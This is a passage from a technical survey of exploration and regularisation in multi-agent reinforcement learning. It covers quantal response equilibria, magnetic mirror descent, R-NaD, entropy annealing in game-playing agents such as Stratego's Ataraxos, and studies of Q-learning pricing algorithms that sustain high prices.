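With an entropy bonus, each player's best policy is a softmax over its action values. A quantal response equilibrium is a set of policies for which this holds for every player at once. At temperature $\tau$, each player chooses action $i$ with probability

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(r_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(r_j/\tau)},$$

where $r_i$ is the action's average reward when the other players follow their own equilibrium policies. The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the idea in 1995 to describe people who usually, but not always, choose the better option. In rock-paper-scissors, uniform play satisfies the condition at every temperature, because all three actions earn 0 against it.

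Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, proved that a form of Q-learning with softmax exploration converges to this equilibrium. Each agent in their model keeps an estimate for every action, moves it towards the action's current average reward, and chooses actions by softmax. In continuous time, where the steps are infinitely small, the probability of action $i$ changes at the rate

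$$\dot x_i = x_i\Bigl[\,r_i - \bar r + \tau\Bigl(\log\frac{1}{x_i} - H(x)\Bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $\bar r$ is the agent's average reward and $H(x)$ is its entropy. The term $r_i - \bar r$ makes actions that earn more than average more common, and by itself would produce endless cycles. The term with $\tau$ makes rare actions more common, and the rarer the action, the stronger the effect.

The theorem covers weighted zero-sum polymatrix games. In a polymatrix game, each agent plays a separate two-player game against each of its neighbours in a network and must use the same action in all of them. The game is weighted zero-sum if the agents' payoffs, each multiplied by a fixed positive weight, always add up to zero. Ordinary two-player zero-sum games are the simplest case.

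If every agent has a positive temperature and starts with some probability on every action, the agents converge to a unique quantal response equilibrium. The proof tracks the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the equilibrium $p$ to the current policy $x$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p, x) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{x_i}.$$

This divergence is zero when the policies are equal and positive otherwise. Leonardos and colleagues add up the divergences of all agents, using the game's weights, and show that the rewards cancel out of the total's rate of change. The remainder is negative away from the equilibrium and proportional to the temperatures. If both players in a two-player game use temperature $\tau$, the total divergence shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\tau t}$, where $t$ is training time. At $\tau = 0.2$, it halves within 3.5 units of time. At $\tau = 0.0003$, halving could take up to about 2,300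 units.

In larger networks, it matters that every agent explores. In a two-agent version of matching pennies, exploration by one agent was enough for convergence. Leonardos and colleagues also simulated a chain of seven agents in which only the first three explored. Over 100 runs, the final mixtures of actions of the fourth and sixth agents varied between runs. When all seven agents explored, every run led to the same equilibrium.

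### Why the theorem and the REINFORCE test agree

In the theorem, the steps are infinitely small and every action receives its exact average reward, even if the agent hasn't just tried it. REINFORCE takes finite steps based on a sample of games. These steps push the policy outwards, as in the spiral above, while the entropy bonus pulls it back, so convergence depends on both the step size and the bonus.

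Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, worked out this balance for an update in which each player maximises its expected reward plus $\tau$ times its entropy, minus $1/\eta$ times the KL divergence from its current policy. In a zero-sum matrix game with payoff matrix $R$, players that start close enough to the quantal response equilibrium converge to it if

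$$\tau\left(\tau + \frac{2}{\eta}\right) > \frac{\lVert R\rVert^2}{4}.$$

The norm $\lVert R\rVert$ measures how strongly one player's policy can affect the other's rewards. For matching pennies the norm is 2, so the left-hand side must exceed 1. With $\eta = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the left-hand side is 1.25, and the players converged in the experiments. With the same $\eta$ and $\tau = 0.3$, the left-hand side is 0.69, and the players kept oscillating even though the entropy bonus was positive. They would have converged at $\tau = 0.3$ with a smaller step size, since the left-hand side is 1.29 at $\eta = 0.5$.

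This update still uses exact rewards, whereas REINFORCE adds sampling noise that keeps disturbing the policy even where the exact update would settle. REINFORCE also weakens the incentive to try rare actions. In the smooth Q-learning equation, $\tau\log(1/x_i)$ grows as an action becomes rarer, but REINFORCE multiplies the corresponding term by the action's probability, so it shrinks to almost zero. The theorem excludes a start with only rock. An action with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero under smooth Q-learning too.

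Holeček and Lisý compared bonuses and starting points but not step sizes. The bonus of 0.2 might have kept the players near equilibrium with smaller steps or larger batches of games.

### What exploration costs

The main drawback of an entropy bonus does not appear in rock-paper-scissors, because the game's equilibrium is already uniform. It does appear in a zero-sum game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The row player receives 3 from the column player if both choose heads, 1 if both choose tails, and nothing otherwise.

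If the row player chooses heads with probability $p$, it earns $3p$ on average against heads and $1-p$ against tails. A column player who knows $p$ picks the side that gives the row player less. The row player therefore does best by making the two payoffs equal, at $p = 1/4$, where it earns 0.75 on average against any opponent. At equilibrium, the column player also chooses heads a quarter of the time.

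At temperature $\tau$, the softmax conditions for the two players, with $q$ for the column player's probability of heads, are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{4q-1}{\tau}, \qquad \log\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{1-4p}{\tau}.$$

Solving them gives the policies below. The fourth column shows the least the row player's policy can earn on average, and exploitability is calculated for the pair of policies as before.

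| Temperature | Row plays heads | Column plays heads | Row can be held to | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.253 | 0.247 | 0.747 | 0.003 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |

At temperature 1, the row player chooses heads about twice as often as it should. An opponent that always plays tails limits it to an average of 0.49, about a third less than the value of the game. More training at the same temperature doesn't help, because the players have already reached the equilibrium of the game with the entropy bonus. The problem doesn't show in the self-play score either, because the row player averages 0.76 when the two temperature-1 policies play each other, slightly more than the 0.75 it would earn at the Nash equilibrium.

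Holeček and Lisý found the same drawback in a three-card version of Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards to win prizes. Neither player randomises at the game's equilibrium, but REINFORCE with an entropy bonus of 0.2 kept spreading probability over all actions and never reached that equilibrium.

A lower temperature reduces the bias and makes the policies more accurate, but it does less to stop the cycles. The designer therefore needs a way to remove the bias while keeping training stable.

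### Magnetic mirror descent

One method for this is magnetic mirror descent, from Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, both players replace their current policy $\pi_t$ with

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,q_t(a) \;-\; \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) \;-\; \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t).$$

The term $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,q_t(a)$ is the expected value of the new policy under the current action values $q_t$. Maximizing this term alone would make the player switch immediately to a best response, so in rock-paper-scissors the player would jump from one action to the next.

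The term $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)$ pulls the policy towards a reference policy $\rho$, which Sokota and colleagues call the magnet. If the magnet is uniform, the term has the same effect as an entropy bonus with coefficient $\tau$, and the update is the one Ota and colleagues analysed. The magnet can be any other policy that gives every action nonzero probability. Designers who train language models on feedback use a similar KL penalty.

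The last term, $\frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)$, limits how far the policy moves in one step. It doesn't affect the policies the players settle on, because it is zero once the policy stops changing. Rudolph and colleagues point out that PPO's expected reward, entropy bonus and clipping are counterparts to the three terms.

With a fixed number of actions, the maximisation has an exact solution:

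$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \propto \bigl[\,\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\tau\eta}\,e^{\eta q_t(a)}\bigr]^{1/(1+\tau\eta)}.$$

In the game of heads and tails, suppose both players' policies and magnets are uniform, with $\tau = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$. For the row player, heads is worth 1.5 and tails 0.5, so the update raises its probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.523. Heads is the worse choice for the column player, so its probability of heads falls from 0.5 to 0.477. Repeated updates lead to the policies in the first row of the table.

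Sokota and colleagues proved that in zero-sum matrix games the players converge to the quantal response equilibrium if the step size $\eta$ is at most $\tau/L^2$, where $\tau$ is the temperature and $L$ is the largest payoff in absolute value. The KL divergence from equilibrium then shrinks by a factor of at least $1+\eta\tau$ per step. In rock-paper-scissors, with the largest permitted step size, the divergence is guaranteed to halve within 18 steps at $\tau = 0.2$, but only within 7.7 million steps at $\tau = 0.0003$. Halving the temperature also halves the permitted step size, so it quadruples the number of steps needed under this guarantee.

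### Removing the bias

A designer can start with a high temperature and lower it gradually. Early on, the strong pull leads the players quickly to a rough solution. As the temperature drops, that solution moves towards the Nash equilibrium and the players follow it. In the game of heads and tails, the row player would go from 0.51 to 0.28 to 0.253. If the temperature falls faster than the players can follow, they may start to cycle again.

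The alternative is to keep the temperature and move the magnet. With two actions, the policies come to rest where

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} + \frac{\Delta}{\tau}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the magnet's probability of heads and $\Delta$ is the value of heads minus the value of tails. At the Nash equilibrium, $\Delta$ is zero because both actions earn the same. If the magnets are the equilibrium policies, the players therefore stay exactly at the equilibrium at any temperature. The pull toward the magnets causes bias only when the magnets differ from the equilibrium policies.

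*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) bounds the shift. With entropy as the regulariser, the KL divergence between the players' new equilibrium and the magnet is at most $\varepsilon/\tau$, where $\varepsilon$ is the magnet's exploitability. A magnet that is hard to exploit therefore shifts the solution only slightly.

The designer doesn't know the equilibrium in advance, but can train until the players settle, make the resulting policies the new magnets, and repeat. In the game of heads and tails at temperature 1, the row player chooses heads 51 per cent of the time at the end of the first stage, and 42, 30, 22 and 18 per cent at the end of the next four. This overshoots the equilibrium of 25 per cent, but the figure soon rises again and reaches 26 per cent after the ninth stage.

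The total KL divergence from the Nash equilibrium to the two players' policies falls from 0.26 at the start to 0.14 after one stage, 0.03 after five and 0.006 after nine. But the row player's worst-case score is lower after the fifth stage (0.53) than after the third (0.70), even though its opponent has improved and the pair is closer to equilibrium overall.

### R-NaD

Regularised Nash Dynamics, or R-NaD, is built around this repeated change of reference policy. DeepMind used it to train the Stratego agent DeepNash, and its theory comes from Perolat and colleagues. Where magnetic mirror descent puts the pull in the policy update, R-NaD puts it in the reward. In a matrix game, player $i$, whose opponent is $-i$, receives

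$$r_i' = r_i - \tau\log\frac{\pi_i(a_i)}{\rho_i(a_i)} + \tau\log\frac{\pi_{-i}(a_{-i})}{\rho_{-i}(a_{-i})}.$$

When a player takes an action that it uses more often than its reference policy does, its reward falls and the opponent's reward rises by the same amount, so the game stays zero-sum. For example, suppose a player chooses paper 60 per cent of the time, its reference policy chooses it a third of the time, and $\tau$ is 0.2. Each time the player chooses paper, $0.2 \times \log 1.8 \approx 0.12$ is subtracted from its reward and added to the opponent's.

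Potential-based shaping does not allow this change to the reward, because the penalty depends on the action and on the policy itself. The penalty moves the equilibrium, but it also makes the learning players converge to the new equilibrium instead of circling it. Replacing the reference policy after each stage then leads them back to the equilibrium of the original game. In a neural network experiment on a small poker game, Perolat and colleagues shifted gradually from the old reward to the new one over the first half of each stage to avoid changing the game abruptly.

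In the three-card Goofspiel test, R-NaD with a regularization strength of 0.2 reached the deterministic equilibrium that REINFORCE had missed with an entropy bonus of 0.2. R-NaD's reference policy started out random but could become deterministic, while the entropy bonus kept pulling REINFORCE towards uniform play.

Neither R-NaD nor magnetic mirror descent is clearly faster. Sokota and colleagues report that magnetic mirror descent needed fewer than 1,000 iterations on Leduc poker, a small test game, to reach an exploitability that a forerunner of R-NaD reached after 200,000. Using neural networks on two larger games, Holeček and Lisý found R-NaD less exploitable in one and magnetic mirror descent less exploitable in the other.

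### From tables to neural networks

The proofs apply to policies stored in tables, mostly with exact action values. For magnetic mirror descent with a fixed magnet, Sokota and colleagues proved convergence in matrix games. Their proof also covers games with several moves if the update works on the probabilities of whole sequences of a player's moves. Reinforcement learning agents instead choose an action separately in each situation. When the update is applied that way, they had no proof, but it converged in four small games, including Leduc poker. They tested falling temperatures and moving magnets only by experiment.

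Kubicek and colleagues write that both ways of removing the bias lead to a Nash equilibrium in matrix games and when strategies are expressed as sequence probabilities, and that recent work extends this guarantee to policies that choose separately in each situation.

Perolat and colleagues proved that R-NaD's stages lead to a Nash equilibrium, assuming that the players solve each stage exactly and that every equilibrium of the game uses all actions. They expected the result to hold without the second assumption but could not prove it. Three-card Goofspiel violates that assumption, so R-NaD's success there supports their conjecture but doesn't follow from their theorem.

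Liu and colleagues came closer to ordinary reinforcement learning by proving a result for a policy gradient method that learns from sampled games. The method uses a minimum amount of exploration in every situation and takes smaller steps for earlier decisions than for later ones. It is still limited to tables, and the guarantee covers only the best policy produced during training. That policy comes close to the equilibrium of the game with its added regularisation, but it may not be the last one, and finding it may require measuring exploitability during training.

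A neural network breaks the assumptions of all these proofs. It uses the same weights for different positions, so an update meant for one position changes play in others. It also estimates action values from a limited number of games, so the estimates may be poor in positions the agent rarely reaches. Holeček and Lisý, who combine R-NaD with a learned model of the game, describe their convergence result as idealised for such reasons.

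The evidence for neural networks is therefore experimental. Sokota and colleagues trained agents on versions of tic-tac-toe and the connection game Hex in which players can't see all of their opponent's moves. They estimated exploitability by training a new opponent against each finished agent for 10 million steps. Agents trained with magnetic mirror descent were harder to exploit after 10 million steps than after 1 million, while PPO with its default settings showed no reliable improvement. These estimates can be too low, because a trained opponent may miss the best response. Rudolph and colleagues later computed exploitability exactly and found that well-tuned PPO was competitive too. PPO's earlier poor result was therefore probably due more to its settings, including too small an entropy bonus, than to the algorithm.

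## How quickly to reduce exploration in large games

In a small matrix game, designers can use a formula to calculate how strong an entropy bonus must be for a given step size. No such formula exists for large games with neural networks, so designers have to train agents with different settings and compare the results. Rudolph and colleagues ran the largest comparison of this kind, using the five games for which they could compute exploitability exactly.

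### The size of the bonus

The study compared seven algorithms. Three were general policy gradient methods: PPO, the related PPG, and magnetic mirror descent. The other four came from research on games with hidden information. NFSP, PSRO and ESCHER adapt older game-solving methods to neural networks, and R-NaD was used to train DeepNash.

Rudolph and colleagues drew 50 random combinations of settings for each algorithm, 350 in all, mostly by multiplying the default values by a power of two between 1/8 and 8. They trained every combination on each game with three random seeds, for 10 million steps per run. They then retrained the five best combinations for each game and algorithm with ten new seeds, so that lucky results in the first round would not distort the findings. The two rounds totaled 7,000 runs.

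None of the four specialised methods outperformed the general ones. NFSP and R-NaD matched or nearly matched them in a few cases, while PSRO did poorly in most games and ESCHER in all of them. The three policy gradient methods performed about equally well.

Those methods needed more randomness than is usual for a single agent. Seven popular software libraries set the default entropy coefficient for PPO between 0 and 0.01. The benchmark tested coefficients from about 0.006 to 0.4, and average exploitability was lowest between 0.05 and 0.2. These averages include many runs in which other settings were poor, so they suggest a sensible starting value but not the best coefficient for a well-tuned agent.

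The benchmark provides little evidence about how quickly to reduce exploration, because the entropy coefficient stayed constant within each run while the learning rate, which scales each update to the network's weights, declined. A constant entropy bonus also suits some games better than others. In 3×3 Dark Hex, the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins, so a permanent incentive to play randomly can't improve that player's final policy, although it may help the agent find the strategy.

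Rudolph and colleagues expected the general methods to do well and tuned all the algorithms themselves, so they published every run and setting for others to check. Four of their five games are similar, and they tested only one algorithm from each older family, although dozens of variants exist. Some specialised methods might need settings far from their defaults. Preliminary tests also suggested that all seven algorithms would keep improving after 10 million steps, so a slow learner may look worse here than it would after longer training.

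### An entropy sweep in Big 2

Big 2 is a card game in which four players race to get rid of their cards. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) trained PPO agents by self-play with three constant entropy coefficients. Each agent played 1,000 games against three copies of each of three fixed opponents. One opponent plays at random, a greedy one always plays its weakest legal combination, and a stronger one follows rules for keeping useful cards together. The table gives the agents' win rates. An agent no better than its opponents would win 25 per cent of games.

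| Entropy coefficient | Random opponents | Greedy opponents | Stronger rule-based opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.4% | 58.2% | 37.1% |
| 0.05 | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| 0.10 | 87.0% | 60.3% | 39.7% |

Without the bonus, the agent often gave its favourite action a probability above 90 per cent, even on the opening play, where several plans are reasonable. Patwa suggests that randomness helps an agent explore and keeps it from becoming predictable. But predictability can't explain these win rates, because the opponents follow fixed rules and never adapt. The agents with a bonus probably won more because they had learned more during self-play.

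Each row comes from a single training run. Against the stronger opponents, the coefficient of 0.05 led 0.10 by 3.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.2 from the limited number of games alone. Differences between training runs would add to that uncertainty. The best of the three coefficients falls within the range that did well in the benchmark, but three runs are too few to locate the optimum.

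### Annealing in Stratego

Designers can avoid the compromises of a constant coefficient by annealing it, or gradually lowering it during training. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026) annealed the coefficient when training Ataraxos, a Stratego agent. They also annealed the learning rate, so training began with strong regularisation and large updates and ended with weak regularisation and small ones.

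In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and then the players take turns moving them. Ataraxos uses one network to arrange the pieces and another to choose moves. The move network's objective combines PPO's clipped reward term with two KL penalties. One discourages large changes from the policy that played the training games. The other pulls the policy towards a fixed reference policy, as in magnetic mirror descent.

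Ataraxos's reference policy picks a movable piece at random and then one of that piece's legal moves at random, whereas an entropy bonus favours all moves equally. Suppose a player has two movable pieces, one with a single legal move and the other with nine. An entropy bonus pulls the policy towards moving the second piece 90 per cent of the time, while the reference policy moves each piece half the time.

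At training iteration $n$, the weight on the reference policy and the learning rate are

$$\alpha_n = \frac{0.05}{n^{0.3}}, \qquad \ell_n = \frac{0.5}{n^{1.1}},$$

except that $\ell_n$ never goes above $10^{-4}$ or below $5\times10^{-6}$. The run lasted about 42,000 iterations. Over the first 2,300, the learning rate stays at its upper limit while the regularisation weight falls from 0.05 to 0.005. Over the next 33,000 or so, the learning rate falls by a factor of 20 and the weight only from 0.005 to 0.002. Most of the reduction in regularisation therefore comes before the updates start to shrink.

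Suppose the reference policy treats two moves equally, but one is better by 0.2, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. At a penalty weight of 0.05, the best policy under the penalty picks the better move 98 per cent of the time. If the difference is only 0.005, it picks the better move just 52 per cent of the time at a weight of 0.05, but 92 per cent at 0.002. The agent can therefore learn to avoid blunders early in training, but it can act consistently on small advantages only once the weight has fallen.

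Sokota and colleagues compare the regularisation to a reserve of energy. Lowering the regularisation too cautiously left the agent's play underdeveloped. When they lowered it too aggressively, the agent improved quickly at first, but its policy lost its randomness and with it much of its ability to keep learning, and the agent was often easy to exploit. They observed this during development and did not measure it in a comparison, but it is consistent with the fact that policy gradient methods have difficulty relearning actions they have almost stopped taking.

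They also tested versions of the agent with parts of the method removed, using three seeds for each. Removing the annealing of either the regularisation or the learning rate materially changed performance. They didn't retune the other settings, so the test shows only that annealing mattered to this design. An agent designed around constant values might lose less performance without annealing.

The choice of training data can also affect how random the policy becomes. Ataraxos trained on at most a quarter of its moves, those with the largest estimated advantages, positive or negative. In a single run without this filter, the policy became much more random and learned less from each game. One possible reason is that many positions offer several moves of almost equal value. The reward barely favours any of these moves over the others, so the pull towards the reference policy dominates. Leaving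 such moves out of the data would weaken the overall pull even if the coefficient stays the same.

### Results against human players

Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, losing 1 and drawing 4. Niemeijer knew that the agent would not adapt to him, so he could search for a weakness and use it repeatedly. The match therefore tests exploitability better than a few games against an unprepared opponent would, although even a champion may miss the best response. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games and lost the other two.

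DeepNash had won 19 games and lost 9 in a similar demonstration two years earlier, including a loss to Niemeijer. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash cost between 3 and 4.5 million dollars to train, compared with less than 8,000 dollars for Ataraxos, and used about 30 times as many self-play games. Annealing is only one possible reason for the difference, because Ataraxos also searches before each move, filters its training data and uses different networks. The two agents can't play each other because DeepNash's code no longer runs.

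Human players found Ataraxos's arrangements less predictable than people's and its pieces harder to identify from their movements. They also noticed that it uses some common bluffs less often than people do and uses others that people consider too risky. Some of this unpredictability may be left over from the regularisation, which was still slightly above zero at the end of training. But good Stratego requires a lot of randomness anyway, so the agent's style doesn't show how much the exploration schedule contributed.

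### Randomness in search

Ataraxos also limits how far its policy changes during a match. Before each move, it samples possible identities for the opponent's hidden pieces and simulates 1,000 continuations to estimate the value of each legal move. It then updates its policy for that position once more, regularised by the KL penalties from training, and draws a move from the result.

Search raised Ataraxos's rating from 2095 to 2218 Elo. Without the penalty for departing from the reference policy, the rating was 2174, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so that penalty may not have mattered. Without the penalty for departing from the network's policy, the rating dropped to 1733, far below the rating without search. The simulations use Ataraxos's own network for both players, and Sokota and colleagues explain that unrestricted search exploits quirks of that network that other opponents don't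 share.

AlphaZero uses randomness in search for a different purpose. Chess, shogi and Go have no hidden information, so it doesn't need to be unpredictable, but it does need to discover moves that its network underrates. During self-play, AlphaZero mixes random noise into the network's move probabilities at the root of the search, which is the current position. The noise has a weight of 25 per cent. In a chess position with 30 legal moves, a move that the network gives a probability of 0.1 per cent would receive on average

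$$0.75 \times 0.1\% + 0.25 \times \tfrac{1}{30} \approx 0.9\%.$$

The noise is uneven, so in any one position a few moves get most of it. The search examines these moves more closely and drops them if they lead to bad positions. Epsilon-greedy exploration, by contrast, plays its random moves without checking them. Because the search rejects most of the bad moves, AlphaZero can keep the noise at the same strength throughout training, though its designers switch it off for matches.

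### The shape of the schedule

Straka and colleagues trained their superhuman Generals.io agent with schedules much like those of Ataraxos. The learning rate fell from $10^{-4}$ to about $2\times10^{-5}$, and the entropy coefficient from 0.05 to about 0.006. Both followed a power law, which drops steeply at first and then levels off, whereas a linear schedule subtracts the same amount at every iteration.

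A power law and a straight line can differ a lot even if they start and end at the same values. After 1,000 of about 39,000 iterations, the entropy coefficient is 0.013 under the power law, but it would be 0.049 on a straight line to the same final value. Halfway through, the values would be 0.007 and 0.028.

Straka and colleagues trained three agents to test whether the shape of a schedule matters. One used power laws for both the learning rate and the entropy coefficient, and each of the others replaced one of them with a linear decline. All three reached similar Elo ratings. The researchers suspect that a schedule's shape matters less than its range, meaning the values it moves between.

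Their test offers some support for the first half of that idea, but it can't rule out moderate differences between shapes. It ran each pair of schedules only once, always with the same random seed, and no pair combined two linear declines. Luck can have a large effect in this game. In another experiment, five agents with identical settings but different seeds ended between 1669 and 2133 Elo after 24 hours. The second half of the idea remains a guess because the test wasn't designed to compare narrow ranges with wide ones.

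The result is also consistent with the Stratego ablation, because Sokota and colleagues compared annealing with no annealing, while the Generals.io test compared different ways of annealing. A designer may need to reduce regularisation and step size over time, but may not need to find one exact schedule.

Schedules from other games suggest that the range can vary too. Sokota and colleagues also trained agents for Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces per player, and for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The table compares the schedules, using the move network's schedule for each of the two Stratego games.

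| Game | Regularisation coefficient | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stratego | 0.05 to 0.002 | $10^{-4}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ |
| Barrage | 0.04 to 0.006, then constant | constant at $2.15\times10^{-5}$ |
| Hanabi | 0.037 to 0.030 | $3.5\times10^{-4}$ to 0 |
| Generals.io | 0.05 to 0.006 | $10^{-4}$ to $2\times10^{-5}$ |

The coefficients are only roughly comparable, because they weight a KL penalty in the two Stratego games and an entropy bonus in the other two. Straka and colleagues also rescale the advantages in every batch, which changes how much a given coefficient matters relative to the reward.

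In Barrage, the regularisation coefficient reaches its minimum after about 560 iterations. At the pace of the main Stratego run, that would take a little over two hours, and the Barrage agent trained for 12 days, so its move network had a constant coefficient and learning rate for nearly all of its training. Even without search, the agent won 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players, by 29 wins to 17, 36 to 12 and 26 to 21, with the remaining games drawn. A schedule that matters in full Stratego may be unnecessary in a smaller game, or a well-chosen constant learning rate may do almost as well. Nobody has published a direct comparison for Barrage.

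In Hanabi, the entropy coefficient falls by only about a fifth while the learning rate falls to zero. The players share one score, so no opponent can exploit a predictable policy, and the cycling seen in zero-sum games is less of a concern. The resulting agents set new records for every number of players from two to five. This shows that a nearly constant entropy bonus can work in a cooperative game, but not that it works better than a declining one.

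Averaging a network's weights over recent training can partly replace a declining learning rate. For matches, both teams used a running average of the weights instead of the latest ones. In Generals.io, the average covers roughly the last 1,000 iterations, a short enough stretch for the weights to remain similar enough to average. In three large training runs, Straka and colleagues found the averaged agent stronger than the latest one at every test from iteration 4,000 onwards, by 65 Elo on average. The lead had shrunk to 32 Elo by iteration 39,000, possibly because smaller updates left less variation to smooth out. Across three seeds, Sokota and colleagues found that weight averaging gave similar or better mean strength and less variation between seeds.

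## Exploration schedules in competing pricing algorithms

Stratego and Generals.io are zero-sum games, but two sellers in the same market can both gain by keeping prices high at their customers' expense. Either could earn more for a while by undercutting the other. The way a learning agent explores affects whether it discovers this short-term gain and whether it also learns how its rival will respond.

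### A simulated market

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two sellers of similar products, each with a unit cost of 1. The competitive price, which is the Nash equilibrium of a single period, is about 1.47. The monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, is about 1.9.

Each seller is a Q-learning agent that chooses each period among 15 equally spaced prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. Its reward is its profit in that period. The state consists of both sellers' prices from the previous period, so there are 225 states and each seller's table has 3,375 entries. This memory lets a seller respond to a rival's price cut. The sellers can't communicate and start with no knowledge of the market.

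Exploration is epsilon-greedy with an exponential schedule:

$$\epsilon_t = e^{-\beta t}$$

At $\beta = 4\times10^{-6}$, $\epsilon$ halves about every 173,000 periods, and each seller makes about 250,000 random choices in total. Some entries of the table come up only if both sellers priced at random in the previous period and the seller prices at random again. Calvano and colleagues calculate that this happens about 20 times per entry. Because the number of random choices is finite, the sellers eventually stop exploring.

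A run ended once neither seller's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods. Calvano and colleagues then compared the average profit per seller, $\pi$, with the profits at the competitive and monopoly prices, $\pi_N$ and $\pi_M$:

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi-\pi_N}{\pi_M-\pi_N}$$

This profit gain is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. The researchers tested 100 step sizes between 0.025 and 0.25, each with 100 values of $\beta$ up to $2\times10^{-5}$, and ran every combination 1,000 times. The average profit gain was between 0.70 and 0.90 across the grid. It tended to be highest when exploration declined slowly and the step size was small, but it fell if the decline was too slow or the step size too small.

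With the same schedule, the gain fell from 0.85 to 0.64 with three sellers and to 0.56 with four. More sellers also mean a much larger table, so the sellers explore each entry less under the same schedule. When the researchers slowed the schedule for three sellers and reduced the step size, the gain rose to almost 0.75. In this market, more exploration before the sellers settled often led to higher prices.

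### A forced price cut

To find out why the sellers didn't undercut each other, Calvano and colleagues let their strategies settle and then forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. The other seller followed its learned strategy, and the first returned to its own in the next period.

The rival responded by also cutting its price. When both sellers had settled on 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first seller's discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

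After a small forced price cut, both sellers lowered their prices further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues see this as evidence of punishment, because prices that were merely drifting back to their earlier level would not first fall further.

### Learned punishment or a missed opportunity

High prices alone don't show that sellers have learned to punish price cuts. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 per period when both charge a high price and 6 when both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 15 and the other earns 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, if both charge the high price forever, each earns a discounted total of $10/(1-0.9) = 100$.

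If the rival responds to a price cut by charging the low price from then on, undercutting is worth $15 + 0.9\times60 = 69$, so keeping the price high is better. If the rival never responds, undercutting forever is worth 150, and keeping the price high is a costly mistake. An observer who sees only the high prices can't tell the two cases apart.

Abada and Lambin (2023) argue that seemingly collusive behaviour may be a mistake caused by imperfect exploration rather than the result of sophisticated strategies. In their simulations of battery operators, independent learning agents quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. They also show that a regulator could improve the outcome by intervening during learning.

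Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that such mistakes occur. They cite a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak in which short-sighted Q-learning agents with no memory restricted output even more than agents that could remember and plan. An agent without memory can't punish a price cut, so punishment can't explain that result.

### When high prices lock in

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, proved that a high price can become permanent once exploration ends. Their sellers use softmax exploration until a deadline $T$ and then always choose the price with the highest estimate. Each seller's state is again the set of prices from the previous period.

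Let $p^C$ be the high price and $\mathbf{p}^C$ the state in which every seller has just charged it. All sellers charge $p^C$ in every period after exploration ends if two conditions hold for each of them:

- The high price has the highest estimate both in the state the sellers are in at the deadline and in $\mathbf{p}^C$.
- In $\mathbf{p}^C$, the estimate for any other price $p$ is no higher than the value of charging the high price forever:

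$$Q_T(\mathbf{p}^C,p) \le \frac{\pi(p^C)}{1-\gamma}$$

In the example above, suppose both sellers have just charged the high price, and each estimates that the high price is worth 80 and the low price 70. Both conditions hold. From then on they charge the high price, and its estimate rises towards 100. The estimate for the low price stays at 70 because neither seller tries it again.

If the estimates were 110 and 105, the high price would still rank first, but the second condition would fail. The estimate for the high price would drop towards its true value of 100 and, once it fell below 105, the seller would try undercutting.

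The theorem doesn't require these estimates to be correct. A value of 70 for undercutting is about right if the rival would punish it, but far too low if the rival would not respond. The theorem therefore explains why high prices persist in either case.

Chica and colleagues also proved that sellers whose estimates all start at zero can lock in a high price without learning any punishment. This can happen when every seller happens to charge that price throughout the exploration period, so none learns what undercutting would earn. Their lower bound on the probability of lock-in rises with less exploration, but with two sellers and 15 prices it never exceeds 1 in 50,625. The true probability may be much higher, because the bound counts only one route to lock-in. The same argument shows that sellers can also lock in the competitive price if it earns a profit.

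The theorem also applies when exploration declines fast enough to end after a finite time, as in Calvano and colleagues' market. Chica and colleagues note that after long exploration, low estimates for undercutting are more likely to reflect punishment the sellers have experienced. After short exploration, these estimates may reflect only a lack of experience.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

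The forced price cut is one way to distinguish punishment from a missed opportunity. A more direct check is to fix the rival's final strategy and calculate how much a seller could gain by switching to a best response. This gain would be large if the seller had overlooked a profitable price cut.

Calvano and colleagues made this calculation for every run. With $\beta = 4\times10^{-6}$ and a step size of 0.15, both sellers were playing best responses in about half the runs. On average, they fell short of the best possible payoff by 0.2 per cent. Best responses were less common when exploration declined faster, but the average loss did not exceed 1.2 per cent at any setting. Sellers' failure to find a much more profitable response to their rival therefore can't explain most of the high prices in this market.

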